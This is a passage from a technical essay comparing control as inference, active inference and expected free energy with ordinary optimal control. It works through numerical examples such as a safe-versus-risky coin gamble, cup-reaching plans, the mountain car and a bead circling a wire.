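Suppose a safe action costs 2, and a risky one costs 0 or 10 depending on a fair coin. The risky action has an expected cost of 5, so it is worse on average. The agent starts with equal probabilities for the two actions, and $\lambda$ is 1. The safe trajectory has a weight of $0.5 \times e^{-2}$, or 0.068. The risky trajectory with good luck has a weight of $0.5 \times 0.5 \times e^{0}$, or 0.25, and with bad luck its weight is about 0.00001. Dividing the combined weight of the risky trajectories by the total gives the risky action a probability of 0.79.

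The agent has inferred its own good luck. If it took the risky action and the goal was met, the coin almost certainly landed well, and under $P$ a risky action nearly always costs 0. In reality the coin is still fair:

| Rule | Probability of safe action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Conditioning | 0.21 | 4.36 |
| Matching, with a fair coin | 0.95 | 2.14 |
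| Maximising | 1 | 2 |

Conditioning does worse than choosing at random. Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse, and at $\lambda = 0.25$ the probability of the risky action exceeds 0.999. The safe action becomes more likely than the risky one only when the temperature is above about 3.

Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the problem to how conditioning evaluates the future. In terms of costs, it gives an action the score

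$$c(x,u) - \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-v(x')/\lambda}\big]$$

where $v$ is a version of the cost-to-go that averages over actions in the same exponential way, instead of taking the minimum. Ordinary control would use $c(x,u) + \mathbb{E}[v(x')]$. The exponential average is dominated by the best outcome, so the risky action appears to cost 0.69 instead of 5. That 0.69 is $\ln 2$, the KL divergence from a coin that always lands well to a fair one. As Levine explains it, the inference lets the agent control the world's dynamics as well as its own actions, and charges it for departing from the true dynamics. Here the agent pays 0.69 to rig the coin, which is cheaper than paying 2 to be safe.

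*Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) likewise says that control as inference is inherently risk-seeking. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) notes, however, that the recursion resembles the Bellman equation for risk-seeking control but isn't identical to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference and "not a feature".

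Even so, conditioning can make success more likely. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies agents that collect trajectories, keep the successful ones and imitate the actions in them. Russo proved that exact imitation of this kind never lowers the probability of success. In the safe/risky example, "success" is the event $G$, and conditioning raises its probability from 0.32 to 0.42. But $G$ has a probability of only 0.14 after the safe action and 0.5 after the risky one, so making $G$ more likely isn't the same as lowering the expected cost. Russo similarly warns that defining success as a return above some threshold, a common practice, can make the improvement larger but may misrepresent the real objective.

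The improvement can also be tiny. One of Russo's examples has two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. An agent that plays them equally often and then imitates its wins will play the better machine 50.5% of the time. This raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain. An agent that imitates successful actions also "cannot re-create the luck" that helped those actions succeed. Language models avoid this particular problem when developers fine-tune them on their successful answers, because choosing a word always adds that word to the text.

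### Holding the world fixed

Levine solves this by keeping the coin's odds fixed, so the agent gets as close to $P$ as it can by changing only its policy. The exponential average over next states then becomes an ordinary average. The safe action gets a weight of $e^{-2}$ and the other action gets $e^{-5}$, so the agent chooses the safe action with probability 0.95.

This is matching with a constraint. Levine says the solution may at first seem "a bit unsatisfying" because it abandons exact inference, but then shows that it is a case of the variational inference described earlier. Christiano's suggestion about expected utilities gives the same 0.95.

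Matching against this $P$ also avoids the problem in vV_Vv's example, where the prior was a freestanding distribution over outcomes, so randomness in the world could improve an action's match. This $P$ is built from a base distribution that already contains the fair coin. The coin has the same probabilities in $Q$ and in the base, so its randomness cancels, and only randomness in the agent's actions improves the match.

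The agent still takes the risky action 5% of the time because of that remaining credit. *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (2022) notes that the repair adds the policy's entropy to the objective and so solves a slightly different problem from the original, although the entropy may help an agent explore. Gottwald and Braun give another reason to accept such a term, which is that an agent with limited resources may do best to settle for a spread of choices if narrowing them down takes effort. Neither reason justifies the risky action in this example, because the agent already knows the odds and can easily compare the actions.

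*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) finds that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Some researchers look for the single most probable trajectory, some look for the sequence of actions that makes the goal most probable, summing over random outcomes, and others compute the probability of every action, as in the conditioning above. All three calculations lead to the risky action in the example at $\lambda = 1$. The paper also shows that none of the usual types of inference is exactly equivalent to planning when the world is random, and that Levine's repair gives exact answers only for the version of planning that includes policy entropy.

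They also identify a problem unrelated to optimism. Methods that search for the best trajectory or action sequence commit to the whole sequence in advance, so their plans don't allow for reacting to events. In one test, the agent could make its environment require fewer reactions by giving up some reward. A planner that assumed a fixed sequence did so and earned a reward of 0.33, while the group's own algorithm kept its ability to react and earned 1. In 5,000 small random problems, that algorithm did best when the world was very unpredictable, but the older methods did better when it was nearly deterministic. The group's "planning inference" can still seek risk, but a separate parameter controls how much, and reducing it towards zero recovers ordinary expected reward.

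### Luck and ignorance

A more serious criticism concerns what the agent doesn't know. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, give an example with many actions, only one of which has an unknown reward. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives the same reward every time, either +2 or −2, but the agent doesn't know which. All the others give slightly less than 1. The sensible policy is to try action 2 once. If the reward is −2, the agent gets 3 less than action 1 would have given and never needs to try action 2 again. If the reward is +2, the agent can keep choosing action 2 and get 2 every time.

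Control as inference, in the form Levine presents, replaces the unknown payoff with its average. If +2 and −2 are equally likely, that average is 0, so action 2 looks worse than every other action. With 100 actions and a temperature of 1, the agent tries it less than 0.4% of the time, and adding more mediocre actions lowers that share further. The agent explores at random, without favouring the one action it could learn from. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the framework's "posterior" generally bears little relation to the probability that an action is the best one, given what the agent has seen.

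Optimism is useful here because an agent that believes an unknown action gives a reward of +2 will try it and find out. In the coin example, believing that a fair coin will land well changes neither the coin nor the uncertainty of the next toss. One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible world at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were real. With even odds, it tries action 2 within two rounds on average. O'Donoghue and colleagues also recommend K-learning, a modified form of control as inference that takes the agent's uncertainty into account.

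*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) deliberately uses conditioning for this purpose. Its agent chooses among options whose payoffs drift over time and conditions on its future choices being optimal. This gives more weight to hidden states in which an option will turn out well, so the agent explores without a separate bonus. Conditioning also simplifies the computation, because the agent can score each option separately, whereas the optimal choice depends on the state of all of them together.

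*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) has since proved this weakness of the standard methods in terms of regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the world from the start. On some problems, control as inference with the usual exponential rule for choosing actions has regret that grows in proportion to the number of attempts, so its average loss never shrinks to zero. The result also covers active inference with the same rule, even though active inference rewards gaining information.

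### Which rule each school uses

Ordinary optimal control and expected utility theory correspond to maximising with a flat base. KL control uses matching, and Millidge and colleagues describe it as the only widely used method with a pure divergence objective. Methods that imitate successful trajectories use conditioning, as do Decision Transformers, sequence models that generate actions given a high desired return.

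Control as inference is harder to classify. It starts with conditioning, and Levine's repair makes it a form of matching. But Millidge and colleagues group it with maximising, because its objective is a bound on the log-probability of the goal and rewards entropy in actions but not in outcomes. Both classifications are accurate, because matching describes the whole trajectory with the world held fixed, while maximising describes the observations the agent ends up with.

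Active inference doesn't fit any one rule exactly. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) say that the two schools differ mainly in where they put the goal. Control as inference keeps an unbiased model of the world and adds the goal as a separate likelihood, the event $G$. Active inference puts the goal into the model, as a prior that makes desired observations probable. According to the 2021 analysis, expected free energy, the quantity active inference agents minimise when planning, is a bound on the maximising or matching objective only under certain conditions. Imohiosen and colleagues think the two schools are closer. In their view, active inference is control as inference for an agent that can't see the full state, with a cost defined on observations.

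### Christiano's two algorithms

In the same LessWrong thread, Christiano distinguished two procedures that someone might describe as "minimizing prediction error". In algorithm A, the agent turns its preferences into optimistic beliefs, adjusts all its beliefs to fit together, and then does what it believes it will do. An agent that expects to be holding the cup soon infers that its arm is about to extend, and extends it. In algorithm B, the agent plans by working out what it would observe under each course of action and choosing the one that will lead to the least prediction error. Such an agent might read a textbook to make the world less surprising, or lock itself in a dark room where nothing surprising happens.

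Christiano considered A the more natural reading, and equivalent to forming beliefs separately and then acting to get what you want, which would make the optimistic beliefs "just an implementation detail". But A is conditioning, and the safe/risky example shows that the equivalence can fail. An agent that is also optimistic about the coin takes the risky action most of the time, although it would prefer the safe one if it formed its beliefs about the coin separately. The equivalence requires the agent to be optimistic only about its own actions, and even then its choices remain somewhat random at any temperature above zero.

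Algorithm B applies a prior to predicted observations, so it still needs a choice between maximising and matching. Christiano thought B much more complicated to implement and doubted that people use it, but admitted to judging by the idea's surface implausibility rather than from knowledge of the field. Christiano also warned against counting evidence for A as evidence for B. For instance, a finding that people's movements fulfil their predictions would support A without showing that people choose their plans to avoid surprise. Christiano took Friston to mean B, but Friston's 2011 account of reaching, in which a movement fulfils a prior belief about its own trajectory, is closer to A. Later agents that compare plans by expected free energy are closer to B.

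## Active inference: acting without an explicit cost function

*What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) describes two agents that, like Christiano's algorithm A, expect to do well and then act to make that expectation come true. The first agent's model of how states change already contains the desired behaviour. The second has a prior only over its final state, and infers the actions that lead there.

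Both agents try to keep their observations unsurprising. Surprisal is usually too hard to compute, so the agents minimise *variational free energy* instead:

$$F = -\ln P(o) + \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(x)\,\|\,P(x\,|\,o)\big)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $Q(x)$ is the agent's current belief about the state, and $P(x\,|\,o)$ is the exact posterior. The divergence is never negative, so $F$ is at least as large as the surprisal. For the person who saw no steam above the cup, the surprisal was 0.92 and the exact posterior was 0.5 for each state. If the person still believes that the cup is full with probability 0.8, the divergence adds 0.19 and $F$ is 1.11. The agent can compute $F$ without knowing the surprisal or the divergence, because $F$ is also the average of $\ln Q(x) - \ln P(o,x)$, which depends only on the belief and the generative model. The agent can lower $F$ by correcting its belief,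 which is perception, or by changing the next observation, which is action.

### A prior that contains the policy

Friston and colleagues call the first agent "agency free" because its model has no place for its own actions. The model describes which hidden states follow which, as if they did so by themselves. Separately, the agent knows which sensations follow from which actions. At each step it infers the current state, predicts the next one, and takes the action $u$ whose likely observations fit the prediction best. The action's score is

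$$\sum_{o'} R(o'\,|\,o,u)\sum_{x'} Q(x')\ln P(o'\,|\,x')$$

where $R$ is the probability of the next observation after the action, and $Q(x')$ is the prediction.

In the earlier example of reaching around the milk jug, suppose the agent predicts that its hand will next be above the jug with probability 0.9 and at the jug's foot with probability 0.1. Suppose also that it sees the hand's position correctly 95% of the time. It will see the hand above the jug 90% of the time after an upward push and 10% of the time after a sideways push. The upward push scores −0.58 and the sideways push −2.47, so the agent pushes upward.

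This calculation contains no cost, but the prediction of 0.9 comes from transition probabilities that Friston and colleagues set equal to those the optimal policy would produce. To write them down, someone must already know that policy, which in this example means comparing 3 + 1 with 1 + 5. The first agent therefore shows that a prior can store the solution to a cost problem, but whoever supplies the prior has to solve it. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that active inference "does not solve the optimal control problem explicitly", and add that an agent could learn the transition probabilities.

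They also say that this agent acts exactly as the optimal policy would. That is true when each action has a nearly certain result, but it can fail when chance plays a part. Suppose one action leads to a state with a cost-to-go of 5 with probability 0.6, and otherwise to a state with a cost-to-go of 0. Another action always leads to the first state. If the actions themselves cost nothing, the optimal policy takes the gamble, which has an expected cost of 3 instead of 5. An agent with this policy as its prior predicts the first state with probability 0.6. The safe action always leads to this more probable state, so with the same eyesight it scores −1.26, while the gamble scores −1.47. The agent takes the safe action and incurs a cost of 5, because it chooses the action with the highest score instead of matching the probabilities in its prior.

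Friston and colleagues connect replacing a cost function with a prior to the complete class theorem in statistics. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. According to the theorem, any admissible rule is optimal for at least one pair of a prior and a cost function. There may be many such pairs, so a different prior with a different cost can produce the same choices. This supports the idea that a designer can move a goal from the cost into the prior. It also means an observer can't tell from the choices alone whether an agent's goal is in its cost or its prior.

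### Working back from the goal

The second agent does find its own policy. Its model includes *control states*, hidden variables that represent actions it might take in the future. The agent infers them like any other hidden variables, and they need not match what its body can do. The model gives a probability for each final state and each control state, and the probability of the previous state given the next state and the control. The transitions therefore run backwards, and encode "where I came from, not where I am going".

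In the jug example, the prior puts all the probability on the hand being at the cup after two moves. The hand must have come from above the jug if the last control was a drop, or from the foot of the jug if it was a sweep around the side. The trajectory must also start at the hand's present position. Both reaches meet these conditions, so if all the control states are equally probable, exact inference gives each reach a probability of 0.5.

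To make the agent prefer the easier reach, the designer has to make the prior over control states depend on effort. If the probability of each control is proportional to the exponential of minus its effort, the two reaches, with total efforts of 4 and 6, again have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Friston and colleagues describe this part of the prior as a cost on control, and say that the full setup corresponds to a control problem with a cost on the final state and further costs on control. In this example, each cost is replaced by a corresponding part of the prior.

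Exact inference is too slow for long trajectories, so the agent uses an approximation that ignores how its beliefs about different moments depend on each other. It repeatedly revises its belief about each moment using its beliefs about the moments before and after. Information about the goal spreads backwards and information about the present spreads forwards until the two are consistent. The agent then chooses the action whose observation best fits the predicted next state, as the first agent does. Because it conditions on reaching the goal, it can also be too optimistic about luck, as in the coin example.

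### The mountain car

Friston and colleagues tested the second agent on a standard control problem in which a car has to park partway up the side of a valley. The engine is too weak for the car to drive straight there, so an agent that always moved closer to the goal would never reach it. The car must first back up the opposite slope and then use the momentum from rolling down.

Position (from −2 to 2) and velocity (from −3 to 3) were each divided into 32 intervals, making 1,024 states. There were five levels of control, from strong acceleration to the left to strong acceleration to the right, all equally probable in advance. The agent could see its state directly and already knew how the car moved, though the motion included some random variation. The only goal was a prior that the car would be at position 1 with zero velocity at the end of the 16 time steps.

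The car started at position 0. Before each action, the agent ran eight rounds of inference. It backed away from the parking place, gathered speed and reached the goal. It followed fairly closely the trajectory it had anticipated. It was sometimes unsure which control state was active, but the action it took always matched the most probable one.

The agent had no reward for backing away and no table of values for the states along the route, so it found the detour by inference. The agent in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* also solved this problem without learning values but, unlike this one, needed a cost function to specify the goal's location. *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing* repeats the detour with different software. Its car looks 20 steps ahead and backs up first, while a car at full throttle to the right never gets over the steepest part.

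However, the simulation doesn't show that a prior can do anything here that a cost function can't. A cost on the final state, low at the parking place and high everywhere else, contains the same information, and an optimal controller using it would also have to back up first. The 2012 test was a single simulated run that didn't include such a controller for comparison, so it provides no evidence about which method finds the better route.

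### Expected free energy

Later agents compare plans before acting, which makes them more like Christiano's algorithm B. The change began with Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, in *The anatomy of choice*, who in 2013 gave the agent a prior belief that its actions would minimise the KL divergence between the states it could attain and the states it desired. The desired states now had a distribution of their own, the preference distribution. The present form of the theory scores each plan by its *expected free energy*. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write it as

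$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(x\,|\,\pi)\,\|\,P_{\text{pref}}(x)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\sum_x Q(x\,|\,\pi)\,H\big[P(o\,|\,x)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

where $\pi$ is a plan (a fixed sequence of actions), $Q(x\,|\,\pi)$ is the distribution over states that the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and $P_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference distribution. Risk measures how far the predicted states depart from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations in those states, so it is high when the agent expects to end up where its senses are unreliable. The standard agent gives each plan a probability proportional to $e^{-G}$, and then takes the most probable next action.

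Suppose a person can reach for a cup on a lit table, with a 60% chance of getting it, or for a nearer cup on a dark shelf, with a 90% chance. The preference distribution assigns probability 0.45 each to holding a cup in the light and holding one in the dark, and 0.1 to an empty hand. Holding a cup in the dark produces either of two observations with equal probability, so the entropy of observations in that state is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Each of the other two states always produces a single observation, so its entropy is zero.

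| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit table | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Dark shelf | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 0.37 |

The dark shelf has the lower risk, but its ambiguity makes it the worse plan overall. The person accepts a 60% chance of a cup instead of 90% to see clearly, even though the task is then over and a clear view is no longer useful.

The risk term can also produce odd results by itself. A plan that always got the lit cup would have a $G$ of 0.80, worse than the 0.73 of the plan that fails 40% of the time. This happens because risk measures how far a plan's outcomes are from the preference distribution, and always holding a cup in the light is further from it than a mixture of successes and failures. Stronger preferences remove both problems. If the empty hand has a preferred probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, with the rest still split evenly,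 $G$ is 1.39 for the dark shelf, 1.59 for the lit table, and 0.70 for certain success in the light.

### Whether this is a cost function

*Embodied skillful performance* states that active inference replaces value functions with a prior preference over sensory outcomes. Yet Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, call expected free energy a cost function, and it does give each plan a number that the agent tries to minimize.

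Rewriting $G$ makes it easier to see which part is an ordinary cost. If the preferences are over observations, a common version is

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P_{\text{pref}}(o)\big] - \text{expected information gain}$$

The information gain is the KL divergence from the agent's belief after an observation to its belief before it. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses active inference to design experiments, points out that the preference term is an expected utility whose reward is $\ln P_{\text{pref}}(o)$. The negative of this reward is the surprisal of the observation under the preferences, which is the cost that the reverse translation produces with a flat base and a temperature of 1. The preference term therefore still uses a cost function, written as the negative logarithm of a distribution.

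The information gain, by contrast, depends on what the agent believes before and after it looks. No fixed cost on states of the world could reproduce it, because a second look at the same cup tells the agent nothing new. It becomes an ordinary cost only if the state includes the agent's beliefs, much as the notebook rule did once the state included a count of crossings.

Imohiosen and colleagues argue that active inference closely matches control as inference. They treat the past and future as one series of measurements, in which the past measurements are real and the future ones are the observations the agent wants. At the present moment, the assumed spread of the measurements changes from sensor noise to a scaled inverse of the cost weights. A single inference then estimates the state from the past and finds the controls for the future. In a demonstration with a linear system, their method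 estimated the state for 50 steps under random controls, then switched to control and reproduced the standard solution for quadratic costs.

This demonstration could not have revealed a difference in information seeking, because in a linear system with fixed Gaussian noise the agent learns the same amount whatever it does. The information term is therefore equal for every plan. Their version of free energy also treats the desired observations as data already received, whereas expected free energy averages over the observations the agent predicts. In 2020, they judged that active inference did not yet perform as well in practice as the best optimal control methods.

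Millidge and colleagues used expected free energy and did find a difference, which comes from where the goal enters the model. Active inference and control as inference both score a plan by the average of $\ln Q(x) - \ln P(o,x)$, the earlier expression applied to predictions. The joint probability $P(o,x)$ can be split into $P(o)\,P(x\,|\,o)$ or $P(x)\,P(o\,|\,x)$. Active inference uses the first split and puts the goal into $P(o)$. This leaves $\ln Q(x) - \ln P(x\,|\,o)$, whose average is minus the information gain. Control as inference uses the second split and adds the goal as a likelihood. The remaining term, $\ln Q(x) - \ln P(x)$, is zero because the agent predicts states with its own model.

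They checked this by building a version of active inference with the goal in the likelihood. The information gain disappeared, and the objective became exactly that of control as inference for an agent that can see the state. They also note that ordinary active inference becomes KL control when the agent can see the state. So the two schools differ mainly when the agent has something to find out.

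### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues asked when an active inference agent would earn as much reward as possible. They assumed that the agent knows how its actions change the world and that its inferences are exact. They gave each state a preferred probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the state's reward and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature.

As $\beta$ grows, the reward increasingly dominates the other terms in $G$. In the limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie for the highest expected reward, the agent takes the one with the most varied future states and the clearest observations. At any finite $\beta$, the plan with the lowest expected free energy may not have the highest expected reward, as in the example of the cup on the lit table.

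Even in the limit, the standard agent is certain to choose the best action only when it plans one step ahead. When it plans further ahead, it compares fixed plans, which have the drawback Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues identified. Suppose one first move leads at random to a left or a right room, and each room needs a different second move. Any fixed plan that starts this way succeeds half the time, but an agent that checked which room it was in before moving again would always succeed. If another first move leads to success 60% of the time, the standard agent will choose that one.

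A later version, *sophisticated inference*, fixes this by calculating expected free energy backwards from the last step:

$$G(x,u) = \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(x'\,|\,x,u)\,\|\,P_{\text{pref}}(x')\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{u'} G(x',u')\big]$$

This recursion applies to an agent that can see its state, so there is no ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues proved that it gives the best action over any finite number of steps as $\beta$ goes to infinity, because it then coincides with the backward calculation of optimal control. Even at finite $\beta$, it has the form of Bellman's equation, with the KL divergence as the immediate cost and the expected minimum of $G$ as the cost-to-go. The agent that reliably maximises reward therefore also uses a cost-to-go, which the 2012 agents were meant to avoid.

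### Deriving expected free energy from inference

Expected free energy ($G$) is not exactly variational free energy ($F$) averaged over the future. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) acknowledges that this common description is technically incorrect. It therefore isn't obvious why an agent that minimises $F$ should choose its plans using $G$.

de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, an earlier paper with the same title as the 2026 one, gave a derivation. They start with the agent's model of the future and multiply it by the preference distribution and three further factors, which they call *epistemic priors*. The first makes a plan more probable if it leads to more varied states, by a factor of $e^{H[Q(x|\pi)]}$. The second makes a state less probable if its observations are unpredictable. The third makes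 an observation more probable if it would teach the agent more about the fixed parameters of its model. With these factors, the variational free energy becomes

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[G(\pi)\big] + \text{complexity}$$

where $G$ now also rewards learning about parameters, and complexity is the divergence of the agent's beliefs about the future from its original model. An agent that minimises this $F$ gives up some expected free energy in exchange for a smaller change in its beliefs.

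The mathematics is correct, but the result depends mostly on the epistemic priors. A prior is normally fixed before inference starts, but these are computed from $Q$, the result of the inference, so they change whenever the agent's beliefs change. They are also chosen so that each cancels a particular leftover term in the proof. Since an exponential turns any bonus into a factor in a probability model, the same method could produce many other objectives. The derivation shows that an agent can plan with expected free energy by minimising a variational free energy, but it doesn't show that the original principle requires this. De Vries and colleagues present the result as conceptual, and say that computing and updating the epistemic priors in practice is not straightforward.

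### Competing definitions

The literature also contains several formulas for $G$, which are not always equal. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues compare four. Two measure risk plus ambiguity, one with preferences over states and the other with preferences over observations. The third is the version with information gain. The fourth is the expected surprisal of states and observations under the preferences, minus the entropy of the predicted states.

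One attempt to derive all four formulas from a single definition of $G$ considered two candidates. If $G$ is defined with risk over states, there is an argument for the definition, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred distribution, but only the fourth formula follows from it. If $G$ is defined with risk over observations, the information-gain formula is equal to $G$ and the other two are upper bounds on it. In this sense the second definition recovers all four formulas, but nobody has rigorously justified it.

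Whether risk is defined over states or observations can make a large difference to behaviour. Suppose there are two states, and a sensor that reports the right one 60% of the time. The agent prefers the first state with probability 0.9, which implies preferring the first reading with probability 0.58. One plan is certain to lead to the first state, and the other is certain to lead to the second. With risk over states, the plans have risks of 0.11 and 2.30, so the agent gives the first plan a probability of 0.9. With risk over observations, the risks are 0.001 and 0.065, and the first plan's probability is only 0.52. The ambiguity is the same for both plans, so it doesn't affect these probabilities. Risk over observations makes the agent almost indifferent between the plans because its poor sensor would hardly distinguish the two states.

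With such a sensor, some preferences over observations have no equivalent preference over states. Champion and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants the first reading 80% of the time. No mixture of the two states can produce that reading more than 60% of the time, and solving for the state probabilities gives 2 and −1. The agent can still plan with this preference by using the formula for observations. The problem does not arise when each observation identifies the state exactly.

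### The value of seeking information

Defenders of active inference can accept that expected free energy is a kind of cost and still argue that it is a better one. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) presents it as a principled way to combine exploring with pursuing a goal, and one that can explain every difference in behaviour by a difference in the agent's model of the world. De Vries and colleagues point out that removing the information terms from expected free energy leaves KL control, while removing the risk leaves the statistical theory of choosing the most informative experiment. Da Costa and colleagues add that people explore both at random and to find particular information, so an agent that only maximised reward would be a poor model of them.

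Nuijten and colleagues tested the information terms in simulations. In a T-shaped maze, one of two arms holds a reward, and a cue in a side location reveals which. Agents with the epistemic priors visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 trials. Agents without these priors never visited the cue. They found the reward in 48% of trials using plain variational inference and in 52% with the correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues.

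A second maze added chance, so the best move depended on where the agent had ended up. The agent with epistemic priors again succeeded in every trial, compared with 94% of trials for sophisticated inference and 61% for standard planning by expected free energy. The standard method included the information term, but it compared fixed plans, so it undervalued a cue that was useful only if the agent could react to it.

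In the third test, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only a small area around itself. Nuijten and colleagues found that agents with epistemic priors and agents with the Lázaro-Gredilla correction both succeeded in 89% of trials, though those with epistemic priors took slightly longer, averaging 31 steps instead of 27. Agents using plain variational inference succeeded in 4%. The agents came across the key and door as they moved around, so a separate drive to seek information added nothing.

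The T-maze comparison leaves out a more traditional kind of agent, which treats its beliefs about hidden states as the state and plans with those. Friston and colleagues mentioned in 2012 that this is a standard way to control a system with hidden states. Such an agent would work out that visiting the cue raises its chance of success from one half to one, and would go there without any bonus for information. It would also ignore information it couldn't use, so it would take the cup from the dark shelf. But planning over beliefs quickly requires too much computation as problems get larger, and a bonus for information may then be a useful shortcut.

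## Whether priors can specify goals that cost functions cannot

Friston's 2012 agents had priors that a designer could also have written as costs. Clark also claimed that every cost function has a matching prior over trajectories, "but not vice versa", since a prior can describe a whole path and a reward function only points. The mathematical argument that some priors have no matching cost function comes from Friston and Ao.

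### The argument from circulating motion

*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* describes behaviour as a *flow*, a rule that gives each state a direction and speed of change, like a chart of the currents in a lake. The argument has four steps:

1. Behaviour is a flow through states, with some random disturbance.
2. Any flow splits into a gradient part, which climbs a landscape, and a circulating part, which follows the landscape's contours.
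3. A value function of states fixes only the gradient part.
4. Movements such as walking and writing circulate.

So no value function can specify walking or writing, but a prior over motion can, because it describes the flow itself. Friston and colleagues think this limitation of value functions affects nearly every real movement, including eye movements during reading.

The split into two parts is the *Helmholtz decomposition*, a standard result in vector calculus. Friston and Ao use it in the form

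$$f = \Gamma\nabla V + Q\nabla V$$

where $f$ is the flow, $V$ is the height of the landscape and $\nabla V$ points in the direction of steepest ascent. $\Gamma$ is the strength of the random disturbances, and $Q$ is a matrix that turns the gradient sideways, so that the second term neither gains nor loses height.

For example, let the landscape be a round hill with its top at the centre, $V = -(x^2+y^2)/2$. At the point $(x, y)$, the gradient part pushes in the direction $(-x, -y)$, straight towards the top. The circulating part pushes either anticlockwise round the hill, in the direction $(-y, x)$, or clockwise, in the direction $(y, -x)$.

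If an agent moves like this for long enough, it visits each state with a probability proportional to $e^V$, and the circulating part of the flow doesn't affect that probability. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) also notes that circulating flow leaves the surprisal of the visited states unchanged. Many flows therefore share the same $V$. Friston and Ao conclude that we can derive a cost function from any flow, but can't use cost functions to specify every flow. Their example is the Lorenz attractor, a set of three equations whose solutions loop around two centres forever without repeating. They also argue that value functions can only lead agents to a resting point, and so describe agents who "would optimally do nothing".

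In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (2025), Friston, Parr and colleagues still use the decomposition, but they call this use heuristic and warn that the decomposition may be only approximate for turbulence and some discrete systems. Their main objection to Bellman's approach is now that it scores states when it should score beliefs about states. But as with information gain, a controller can meet this objection by treating its beliefs as the state.

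### How value acts through a body

The weak point of the argument is the claim that a value function fixes only the gradient part. An optimal controller doesn't push the state straight up the landscape. It chooses the action that raises value fastest, given how the body moves under each action. Friston and Ao write this condition themselves:

$$\pi(x) = \arg\max_u \; f(x,u)\cdot\nabla V(x)$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the best action in state $x$, and $f(x,u)$ is the motion resulting from action $u$. If actions have their own cost, the controller subtracts it. When the body's dynamics make the state circulate, the state can also circulate under the best policy.

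Consider a hand that moves along a line. Its state is its distance $x$ from a target and its velocity $v$, and the muscles control only its acceleration $u$. If the cost per unit of time is $x^2 + u^2$, the standard solution is $u = -x - \sqrt{2}\,v$, and the cost-to-go is $\sqrt{2}\,x^2 + 2xv + \sqrt{2}\,v^2$.

Suppose the hand starts at rest, one unit to the right of the target. Steepest descent on the cost-to-go would change its position immediately, but a hand at rest has to accelerate first. It picks up speed to the left, overshoots the target by about 4% of the starting distance, and comes back. On a graph of velocity against position, this path is a spiral. The path rotates because position changes at a rate equal to the velocity, whatever the muscles do. The cost function didn't have to specify the rotation, because the controller uses a model of how the body moves.

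*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* gives a simpler example, a frictionless mass in a potential well. The mass swings back and forth like a pendulum, and its position and velocity circulate at constant energy. The energy acts as the landscape, and Newton's laws determine the circulating part of the motion.

The word "value" also has two meanings here. In the decomposition, $V$ is the logarithm of a state's long-run probability, but in control theory value is the negative of the cost-to-go, and these can be different functions. If small random forces disturb the hand, the long-run probability of a state depends only on $x^2 + v^2$. At one unit to the right of the target, the hand is then as likely to be moving away from the target at speed 1 as towards it at the same speed. The cost-to-go, however, is 4.83 if the hand is moving away and 0.83 if it is moving towards the target. So showing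 that long-run probabilities leave out the direction of motion doesn't show that the cost-to-go leaves it out.

The claim about gradients holds in one kind of case. If the agent can move the state in any direction, the cost function for actions is the square of the speed, and the state doesn't move by itself, then the best action always follows the gradient. A cursor on a screen roughly meets these conditions, but a walking body doesn't. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a related result. Of all the flows that carry one probability distribution to another in a fixed time, the one with the lowest average squared speed has no circulating part, because circulation adds speed without changing where the probability goes.

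### Going round a circle

Suppose a bead slides without friction on a circular wire, and the goal is to keep it going anticlockwise. A cost on position alone can't express this goal, because clockwise and anticlockwise laps at the same steady speed spend equal time at every position and so have the same total cost. A prior on position alone can't express it either, because both laps have the same surprisal.

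Now let the state include the bead's velocity $\omega$, which is positive when the bead moves anticlockwise. Let the cost per unit of time be $(\omega - 1)^2 + u^2$, where $u$ is again the acceleration. The best action is $u = 1 - \omega$. Starting from rest, the bead reaches 63% of the desired speed after one unit of time and 95% after three, and it never stops going round. Its cost-to-go is $(\omega-1)^2$, which is 0 at the desired speed and 4 at the same speed clockwise. An agent with a value function of states can therefore keep moving indefinitely.

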